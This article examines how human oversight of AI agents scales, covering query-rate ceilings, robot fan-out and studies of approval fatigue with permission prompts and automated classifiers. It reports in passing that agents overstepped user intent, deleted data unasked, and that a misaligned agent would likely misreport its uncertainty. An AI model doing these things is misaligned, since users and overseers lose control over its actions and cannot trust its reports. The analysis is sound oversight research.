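# Why AI agents must ask humans fewer questions per action as they multiply and run longer

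## Agents that ask for help, and what asking costs

Deference-based safety is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system hands the decisions it is unsure about to a human instead of guessing. It applies mainly to AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal someone has given them. The approach depends on the attention of people who know enough to answer, which is hard to increase. A company can start a thousand more copies of an agent within hours, much faster than it can hire and train a thousand more supervisors. If the agents multiply and run for longer while the number of people answering stays about the same, each agent has to ask about a smaller share of its actions.

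### Agents, actions and queries

There is no agreed definition of an agent, as IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from a Singapore government agency, acknowledges. Most definitions include some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts its plan, repeating this loop until the task is done or it needs something from a human. In the post's example, an agent files expenses from a batch of business trip receipts. It reads each photo, extracts the vendor and amount, picks an expense category and submits the claim. The company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent does not know the cap. It may stop and ask whether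 it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

An action here is one step by which an agent reads or changes something outside itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives fetching information from a website and clicking a button as examples. Agents act through "tools", pieces of software that connect the model to a browser, a file system or a payment service, so a single use of a tool is a natural unit to count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses that unit to compare agents that otherwise have little in common. The unit is somewhat arbitrary, and so is any figure for questions per action. Deleting 500 files counts as one action if the agent uses a single command, but as at least 500 if it clicks through them.

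A query is one request by an agent for a human's decision, which the agent sends before it acts. The person who answers is the mentor. (The mentor could also be some other trusted source, but the human case is the one that raises the problem of scarce attention.) Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the exchange a precise form:

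1. The agent observes its current situation.
2. It decides whether to query.
3. If it queries, the mentor shows the action they would take in that situation. The agent takes that action and stores the pair, situation and answer, in memory.
4. If it does not query, it picks an action itself, and learns nothing from the mentor at that step.

Storing the mentor's answer matters as much as getting it. An agent that remembers what the mentor did can act alone when something similar comes up, so one query may settle many later decisions. Without that memory, the agent would have to ask every time the same doubt arose.

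Even when the answer is good, asking takes the mentor's time and makes the agent wait. While it waits, the agent must either do nothing or follow a fallback that is known to be safe. Doing nothing is harmless when the agent is handling an expense claim, but less obviously so when it is driving a car in moving traffic. Anthropic points out that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that made it useful, while one that always continues without asking risks misreading what the user wanted.

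### Why trial and error is not enough

Most learning algorithms find out what works by trying things. This is reasonable if the agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that much of the field assumes this by studying only environments in which an agent can get from any state back to any other, and so faces no real danger.

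The "Heaven or Hell" example shows what goes wrong without the assumption. An agent starts with two possible actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to Heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other leads to Hell, where it receives 0 at every step forever, with no way back. The agent cannot tell which is which from what it can observe at the starting point.

Marcus Hutter gave an early version in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He imagined two worlds that differ only in which first move is the good one. Any first move an agent's program prescribes is ruinous in one of them, so no single program does well in both. Over 1,000,000 steps, the right choice earns 1,000,000 and the wrong one earns nothing. Tossing a coin earns 500,000 on average, but each agent that does so gets either the full amount or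 nothing. More computing power does not help, because the agent has no information about which world it is in. It can find out only by making the first move, and by then it is too late to undo a mistake.

A mentor who knows the two actions removes the difficulty, because the agent can ask once, take the action it is shown, and not ask again for the rest of the million steps. Asking works this well only if the mentor knows the answer and the agent faces few such choices, or choices similar enough that old answers carry over.

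The ambiguous situations agents face in practice tend to be mundane. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from UC Berkeley, Plaut describes a robot that has learned to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase on the counter. Breaking it might be bad, good, or unimportant, and all three are consistent with everything the robot saw in training. Developers could add vases to the training data, but the next unfamiliar object would raise the same doubt, and new kinds of objects keep appearing after training. Plaut concludes that some ambiguity will always remain at deployment, and that somebody has to resolve it then.

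In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Javier García and Fernando Fernández describe an agent that requests a teacher's action only when it reaches a state it does not know. They rejected having the teacher demonstrate the right action in every state, partly because there are far too many states and partly because many of them are useless for learning the task. The teacher's action need not be the best available, as long as it is safer than exploring at random.

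### Catastrophe, horizon and regret

In this literature, a catastrophe is an error of any scale that nobody can repair. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) includes serious medical errors, the crash of a robotic vehicle and discriminatory sentencing alongside bioterrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure. Some irreversible errors can still be repaired. An agent that emails a customer the wrong invoice cannot unsend it, but a corrected invoice and an apology repair the damage. Wiping the only copy of a patient's records, by contrast, is irreparable.

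The horizon, T, is the number of actions over which someone judges the agent's behaviour. An agent that takes one action per second reaches T = 1,000,000 in under twelve days. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each action, so it shrinks as the horizon grows. If each action carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one over a million actions is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require cutting the risk per action to about one in a hundred million.

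Regret measures how much worse the agent does than the mentor would have done. If the mentor would have avoided catastrophe over the whole horizon with probability 99% and the agent does so with probability 96%, the agent's regret is 0.03. The same subtraction applies to reward. If the mentor would have collected 900,000 over a million actions and the agent collects 890,000, the regret is 10,000, or 0.01 per action. Textbooks usually compare the agent with the best possible policy, which is a more demanding standard. An agent with zero regret is only as safe as its mentor, so if the mentor would have caused a catastrophe one time in a hundred, the agent may too.

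Much of learning theory requires only that the average regret per action shrink toward zero. That standard is far too weak for catastrophes. An average of one in a thousand adds up to 1,000 over a million actions, which is tolerable if the unit is a cent but not if it is a crash. A stricter standard requires the total regret to approach zero as the horizon grows. Theorists call such regret subconstant. In an invented example, an agent set up for 10,000 actions might have a total regret of 10%, and one set up for 100,000,000 actions a total regret of 1%. The second total is lower because the designers built more caution into the agent with the longer horizon. Within a single run, the risk an agent has already taken does not go away.

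### Sublinear growth

The number of queries should be judged separately, by whether it grows sublinearly. This means that the query rate, the number of queries divided by the number of actions, tends to zero as the number of actions grows. The table compares an agent that always asks about 10% of its actions with two agents whose queries grow sublinearly.

| Number of queries | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
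|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of actions | 1,000 (10%) | 100,000 (10%) | 10,000,000 (10%) |
| T^(2/3) | 464 (4.6%) | 10,000 (1%) | about 215,000 (0.2%) |
| Square root of T | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 (0.01%) |

In the middle column, if a careful answer takes one minute, the first agent needs about 1,667 hours of human time, or about 208 eight-hour days. The second needs 167 hours, or about 21 such days, and the third needs just under 17 hours.

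With sublinear growth, the number of questions still rises, as every row of the table shows. Only the share of actions that lead to a question falls. A sublinear agent can also ask more questions than a linear one for a long time. An agent that asks once every 10,000 actions has linear growth, but over a million actions it asks only 100 questions, while the square-root agent asks 1,000. Their totals are equal at a hundred million actions, and the square-root agent asks fewer only beyond that point. A sublinear guarantee applies to the long run, and how long that is depends on the rates being compared.

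### Three ways to supervise an agent

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. Humans can be involved in quite different ways, each of which makes different demands on their attention.

In one arrangement, a human approves every action before it happens. In principle nothing gets through unseen, but the human must make one decision per action. In another, the agent acts freely while a human watches and interrupts when something looks wrong. The human time this takes depends on how many hours the agents run and how many of them one person can follow. Its weakness is that the human may interrupt too late. A watcher can stop an agent that is repeating the same fruitless search with little lost, but in Heaven or Hell, stopping the agent after its first step is already too late.

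Under the third arrangement, the agent decides when to ask. Plaut calls this agent-requested supervision, and it is what "asking for help" means. Human effort then depends on the number of queries, the only one of these quantities that can shrink relative to the work done as the agent learns.

In practice, people combine these approaches. Feng and colleagues distinguish five roles for the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer) and argue that choosing among them is a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent may have to consult its user before each step. IMDA recommends fixed checkpoints, where an organisation decides in advance that certain kinds of action, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment, always need approval. Such a rule does not rely on the agent's judgment, but it covers only the dangers that someone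 thought of beforehand, which did not include the vase on the counter.

An agent that decides for itself when to ask for help will not ask if it fails to notice its own uncertainty, and may prefer not to if it has bad aims. Plaut grants that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from those its designers intended, would likely misreport its uncertainty. He replies that asking for help is meant to be part of training an agent, not a way to catch a bad one afterwards. The idea is to build an agent that is unsure of its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask. This answer is coherent, but it narrows the claim to agents that do not know what people want, since deference gives much less protection against agents that know and do not care.

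### The ratio of agents to supervisors

Plaut writes in his agenda that constant supervision "becomes impractical as the number of deployed AI systems grows". Even with one human assigned to each system, he adds, people may respond too slowly to check every action before it happens. IMDA, writing for companies, likewise calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Plaut thinks using a second AI system as the supervisor would not solve the problem, because the supervisor may misjudge unfamiliar situations just as the agent does.

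His solution is agent-requested supervision. If agents call for help only when they need it, one person could look after a large number of them. But in his replies to possible objections, he says that asking for help "may become intractable at a certain ratio of agents to supervisors".

Plaut responds to the objection partly on principle, arguing that people should not deploy agents in high-stakes domains unless they can at least partially supervise them. He acknowledges that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway, and says this is why he also studies agents that act cautiously with nobody to ask. The principle seems right, but it is hard to apply without knowing how many agents one mentor can supervise, and Plaut does not estimate that number. It depends on how many actions each agent takes, what share of them it asks about, and how long a mentor needs to give a useful answer.

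## How much attention each action can get

A short calculation connects these quantities. Suppose R mentors share the work, and each can answer c queries a day with care. Their attention budget is Rc queries a day. A fleet of N agents, each taking a actions a day, takes Na actions in that time. If the fleet asks about a share q of its actions, it sends qNa queries, and the mentors can keep up only if qNa is no greater than Rc. Dividing by Na gives a ceiling on the query rate:

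q ≤ Rc / (Na)

A mentor who spends a minute on each answer and does nothing else for eight hours can give 480 answers a day. Each agent in this example takes 2,000 actions a day.

| Agents (N) | Actions per day | Ceiling on the query rate | Answers available to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 24% | 480 a day |
| 100 | 200,000 | 0.24% | about 5 a day |
| 10,000 | 20,000,000 | 0.0024% | about 1 every three weeks |

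The ceiling is an average over the fleet, so one agent can ask questions about a tenth of its actions on a difficult day if the others ask less. Hiring raises the ceiling only in proportion to the number of mentors. A company would need 417 such mentors to answer queries about 1% of what 10,000 agents do, and 833 for 20,000 agents.

Agents can send more queries than the mentor can answer. Suppose each of the 100 agents asks about 2% of its actions and stops until the answer comes. At full speed the fleet would send 4,000 queries a day, but the mentor answers only 480. At one query per 50 actions, 480 answers are enough for 24,000 actions, which is 12% of what the fleet could have done and no more than 12 agents could have done alone. Where waiting is harmless, this causes no accident, but the owner is paying for 88 agents that add nothing and so has a strong reason to make them all ask less.

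### More agents and faster agents

N and a are both in the denominator, so doubling either one halves the ceiling, and doubling both cuts it to a quarter.

Fleets of a thousand agents already exist, at least in experiments. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two Anthropic projects to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. In the first, published in September 2026, one researcher and dozens of agents took 11 days. In the second, 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. If "dozens" means 50, a researcher working an eight-hour day could have given each agent just under ten minutes a day. With 1,000 agents, each would get about 29 seconds.

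Instead of trying to provide those 29 seconds, Anthropic made one agent the lead and told the other 999 to check with it if a task was unclear, so their questions went to another AI. Software also checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions, so every action still got some scrutiny, but not from a person. The agents had no internet access, and the proof checker rejects any invalid step, so a bad guess wasted little more than time. Agents that make payments or edit patient records have no equivalent of a proof checker.

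Few figures exist for how many actions an agent takes in an hour, but Anthropic's usage data allow a rough estimate. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. In an earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that the median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Ten actions in 45 seconds would be 800 an hour. This is probably too high, because it combines an average with a median, and a few very long turns pull the average duration well above 45 seconds.

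The Fermat experiment gives a lower number. The September agents wrote roughly 6 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), and the thousand-agent team used a third as many. That is about 2 million tokens per agent, or 70,000 an hour. Claude Code writes about 240 words, or 320 tokens, per action. At that ratio, each agent would have taken about 220 actions an hour. Writing proofs differs from ordinary programming, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of text, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

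At 220 actions an hour, the 2,000 actions in the example would take about nine hours. An agent that kept up this pace day and night would take about 5,300 actions a day. One mentor's 480 answers would cover at most 9% of one agent's actions, or 0.009% of those of a thousand agents.

Agents are also getting faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models produce output up to 30% faster than the previous version. An optional fast mode speeds up text generation by as much as 2.5 times, at twice the price. If agents did nothing but generate text, fast mode would lower the ceiling for 100 agents from 0.24% to about 0.1%. The real effect is smaller, because agents also spend time waiting for programs to run and pages to load.

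In the Claude Code data, where one person works with one agent, users send one message per ten actions, a rate of 10%. The rate is about 20% for users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as novices, since each of their messages set off about five actions, and about 8% for experts. Users send many of these messages without being asked, so this is not the rate at which agents ask questions. Still, a mentor who can give 480 answers a day could keep up a rate of 10% for only two agents. The data leave out sessions that run without a user present, in which the rate is presumably lower.

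### Two ways of running longer

Running for longer does not in itself lower the ceiling, because the number of queries a mentor can answer grows in proportion to the number of actions. Suppose ten agents work under one mentor who is on duty every day. In one day they take 20,000 actions and the mentor can answer 480 queries, so the ceiling is 2.4%. In 100 days they take 2,000,000 actions and the mentor can answer 48,000 queries, so the ceiling is still 2.4%.

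This holds only if the mentor's hours keep pace with the agents'. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about the Japanese company Rakuten, describes agents that work through the night while their manager, Yusuke Kaji, sleeps. An agent that goes from eight hours a day to 24 takes three times as many actions, but the mentor answers no more queries than before, so the ceiling on queries per action drops to a third. Questions that come up overnight also have to wait until morning.

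Anthropic concedes in this promotional piece that "Adding more agents doesn't add judgment." Kaji finds that the number of tasks keeps climbing while the number that need a human stays manageable, because the newer model catches more of its own mistakes. If that is right, agents need to ask more questions as the work grows, but not in proportion to it. This is one satisfied customer's impression, though, and the piece gives no figures for total tasks or for those that needed a human.

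The ceiling does fall as the run gets longer when a user hands over a whole task and will answer at most k questions about it. If the task takes T actions, the query rate cannot exceed k/T. The table compares a user who will answer five questions per task with the mentor who stays on duty for ten agents.

| Actions in the task (T) | Ceiling with a mentor on duty for ten agents | Ceiling with five answers per task |
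|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 20,000 | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 200,000 | 2.4% | 0.0025% |

A user with more free time could answer more questions, but the point of handing over the task was not to have to. Most commercial use of agents will probably look more like this than like a staffed control room. Among its own employees, Anthropic found that human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions include more than answers to queries, but the drop suggests that k may shrink even as tasks become more ambitious. Among outside customers, people were involved to some degree in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones.

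The best evidence on how fast the ceiling could fall for users of this kind comes from METR, which tests what AI models can do. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled human would need for it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. (METR calls this a "time horizon", which is unrelated to the horizon T.) *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Five questions spread evenly over a task would come once per 12 minutes of human-equivalent work if the task is one hour long, and once per 5.4 hours if it is 27 hours long.

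If the number of actions grows in proportion to task length, and users keep answering the same number of questions per task, the ceiling on questions per action halves every 3.6 months, a tenfold drop over a year.

Both conditions are open to doubt. METR's figure measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long the agent runs or how many steps it takes, and a better model may need fewer steps for the same job. The task lengths are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.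 The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time matters more for the ceiling, because an error of 2.3 times equals only about four months of growth at the current pace.

A more serious reservation is that people do not delegate everything a model could do. The median Claude Code turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months while METR's task lengths rose. Only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These usage figures predate the current models. A tenfold fall per year is best read as what would happen if users delegated tasks as long as the models can manage.

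### Fan-out, the version from robotics

Robotics researchers ran into the same problem. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly how long the operator needs to get it going again.

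fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

One example is a robot that travels in whatever compass direction the operator sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. If it usually travels for 12 minutes and the operator needs one minute to redirect it, it takes up one minute of the operator's time in every 13. Thirteen such robots would occupy the operator completely.

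The ceiling formula gives nearly the same answer. An agent that takes 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day takes one every 14.4 seconds. If it asks about 2% of them, it works for 12 minutes, or 50 actions, between queries. One mentor who can give 480 answers a day can serve 480 / (0.02 × 2,000) = 12 agents. The fan-out formula allows one more because it accounts for the time a robot is idle while being redirected. An agent that waits a minute for each answer likewise takes slightly fewer than 2,000 actions a day, which leaves the mentor time for a thirteenth agent.

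*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reviews simulations in which one operator could control one to 12 unmanned aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. If each answer takes one minute, a mentor could serve 1,000 agents only if each agent worked for 999 minutes (nearly 17 hours) between questions. At the pace in the example, that is more than 4,000 actions.

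Neglect time can rise without any gain. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the operator can neglect it for longer, but it also gets less done. A company that runs twice as many agents at half the speed likewise gains nothing, because Na has not changed.

They also warn that neglect time and interaction effort are not independent. Their example is a robot that accepts instructions written in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions would take so much effort that the operator would be worse off. Queries can have a similar problem, because a mentor who has heard nothing from an agent for hours has to find out what it has been doing before giving a useful answer. If an agent asks half as often but each answer takes two minutes instead of one, fan-out is still (24 + 2) / 2 = 13.

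Interaction effort is hard to measure because most of it is thinking, and an observer cannot tell when an operator is thinking about a particular robot. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* therefore calculates the effort from measurements of how long robots stayed active and how many one person could run.

The formula leaves out waiting. It treats the robots as if they took turns, each needing help just as the operator finishes with another. In practice two may need help at once, and one of them has to queue. The operator may also fail to notice that a robot is in trouble, which Cummings and Mitchell call a loss of situation awareness. They add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

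fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 12 minutes of neglect time and one minute of interaction, adding two minutes of waiting cuts fan-out from 13 to 5. When Cummings and Mitchell applied the correction to a simulation of unmanned aircraft, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay. The prediction fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where the operator stepped in only for exceptions. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues proposed a further revision, which they found more accurate than the earlier models.

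An agent that asks for help removes some of this delay, since its query alerts the mentor to the problem, but the query still has to wait its turn. If answers take exactly one minute and queries arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of half a minute when the mentor is busy 50% of the time, 1.2 minutes at 70%, and 9.5 minutes at 95%. A fleet operating close to its ceiling therefore spends much of its time waiting, even though the mentor can in principle answer every query.

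The mentor also does worse work under that load. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance deteriorated significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, keeping the mentor within that limit reduces the answers from 480 a day to 336 and lowers the ceiling for 100 agents from 0.24% to about 0.17%.

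## What happens to human review when requests are frequent

The ceiling on the query rate assumes that a mentor spends a minute on each answer. A mentor who just clicked "approve", taking about two seconds each time, could answer 14,400 queries in an eight-hour day instead of 480. The ceiling for 100 agents would then rise from 0.24% of their actions to 7.2%, with no gain in safety. The attention budget therefore has to count only careful answers, and people seem to give fewer of those when requests are frequent.

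Most of the evidence concerns permission prompts. When a programming agent such as Claude Code runs with manual approval, it stops before running a command or changing a file, and the user allows or refuses the action. A fixed rule triggers these questions whether or not the agent is in doubt, so most of them are about harmless actions. After many prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

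### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study in a specially built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

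The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions in the user's place, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. These included 800 that a tester had approved. Letting the testers block commands as well would have raised the total only to 943, because they stopped just six that the classifier allowed.

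Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. At those rates, testers would catch about as many dangerous commands in 480 late answers as in 141 early ones. Part of the drop may have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

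There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% is the normal human rate. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Anthropic was also justifying its switch to automated approval as the default, and a low human score helped its case. The commands were blatantly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what an employee wanted, the classifier missed 17%, and Anthropic warned against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the new experiment still got past the classifier, but he accepts the main point that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce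 safe behaviour.

Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in sessions where people were working on their own projects. The sessions were from May and June 2026, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged all of them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

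People can do much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people without software backgrounds to allow or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants blocked 59.6% of these. The study took about 11 minutes, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Because more than a third of the actions should have been refused, participants had a reason to keep reading the prompts, which Anthropic's testers did not.

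In Yan's study, however, asking people less often did not by itself lead to better answers. Another group set standing rules in advance and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. When an overstepping action reached them, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything. The two groups saw somewhat different actions, since the rules determined which ones came up, and 18 prompts may be too few for fatigue to set in.

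### What approval rates can tell

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. A high approval rate is partly justified, because most prompts are harmless. The automated reviewer in Cursor, a rival programming tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. If roughly that share deserves refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve about 96%. But a user who refused 3% of prompts at random, without reading any, would also approve 97%, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts.

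By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before it starts work. The same users are evidently willing to say no when they have a view on the question. Each plan also covers many actions, so users have fewer requests to read. The two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance, though, since a user may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

Programmers give mixed accounts of how carefully they review requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers suggest that people save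 their attention for the requests that matter. If so, a blatantly dangerous command should get a closer look, yet most of Anthropic's testers approved one. Either people overestimate how careful they are, or they are more careful on their own machines.

One interviewee complained that the prompts defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a conflict between the user's two roles, getting a job done with the agent and supervising it. A full-time mentor doesn't have that conflict, but few users of agents work that way.

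Even attentive users can approve harmful actions when the prompt contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A user who read the prompt carefully would still approve it, and would need several minutes with the script itself to judge the request properly.

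In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions went through on automatic approval. Some users had turned prompting off to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Prompting too often can therefore lead users to turn off all prompts, including the few they would have wanted to see.

### From approving to watching

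In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

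Anthropic thinks people move from approving actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. New users check each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell while results improved, which fits this interpretation. The agent also did some of the supervision itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

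The less favourable reading is that people mostly stop checking. The technology news site The Decoder observed that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps pass without intervening. That figure counts turns rather than individual steps. Each turn contains about ten actions, so interrupting 9% of turns means roughly one interruption per 110 actions. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's classification, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

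Human involvement is lower on complex tasks, at 67% of actions, and this is harder to explain by better technique. Anthropic's partial explanation is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people are checking a smaller share of the hardest work. The 67% is an upper bound, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

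Monitoring also comes too late for some actions. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions in its sample irreversible, and many of those would be repairable. But at that rate, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would take 16 irreversible ones.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the less favourable reading some support. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

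Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they cannot rule out that the agents' code improved, which would also leave reviewers less to comment on. Reviewers also still withhold approval more than half the time, so they are far from rubber-stamping. They judge finished work, which may be easier to take seriously than a series of single commands.

### When more queries catch fewer errors

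A small model shows how frequent queries could make supervision worse overall. Suppose an agent takes 160 actions an hour, of which eight are errors. A mentor with almost nothing to do catches 90% of the errors that reach them, and this chance halves with every additional 40 queries an hour. At q queries an hour, the chance of catching an error is:

0.9 × (1/2)^(q/40)

The number of errors caught also depends on which actions the agent asks about. If it picks them at random, one in 20 contains an error. A more discerning agent asks first about the actions it doubts most. Suppose that, on average, the 10 it doubts most contain 2.5 of the eight errors, the top 20 contain four, the top 40 contain six, and the top 80 contain seven.

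| Queries per hour | Chance of catching an error | Errors caught per hour, random queries | Errors caught per hour, most doubtful first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 0.38 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.64 | 2.55 |
| 40 | 45% | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| 80 | 23% | 0.90 | 1.58 |
| 160 | 6% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When the agent chooses its queries at random, the mentor catches the most errors at about 58 queries an hour, and catches fewer when asked about all 160 actions than when asked about 20. The discerning agent's peak is lower, at about 40 queries, because additional queries contain few errors but still tire the mentor. If it asks about everything, the mentor catches only a sixth as many errors as at the peak.

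Even at the peak, with 40 queries an hour, 5.3 of the discerning agent's errors get through every hour. The agent shows the mentor six of its eight errors, but the mentor misses more than half of those six, and the other two are never reviewed. That error rate may be tolerable if the errors are typing mistakes, but not if any of them could be catastrophic.

All these numbers are invented, and the peak depends on how steeply the quality of answers falls. With random queries, a mentor who answers twice as many in the same time catches fewer errors only if the chance of catching each one falls by more than half. It could fall that far for two reasons. Understanding a request takes time, so ten seconds may be useless for a question that takes thirty to read. A long run of harmless prompts also strengthens the habit of approving.

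Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a human reviewer who tires, using 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from earlier research on when software should hand decisions to people, including *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). Turan's reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the best policy sends the reviewer 72% of the actions and lets through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when the reviewer sees every action. With a capacity of 10, the best policy sends 64% of the actions and lets through 56% of the dangerous ones, compared with 69% when the reviewer sees them all.

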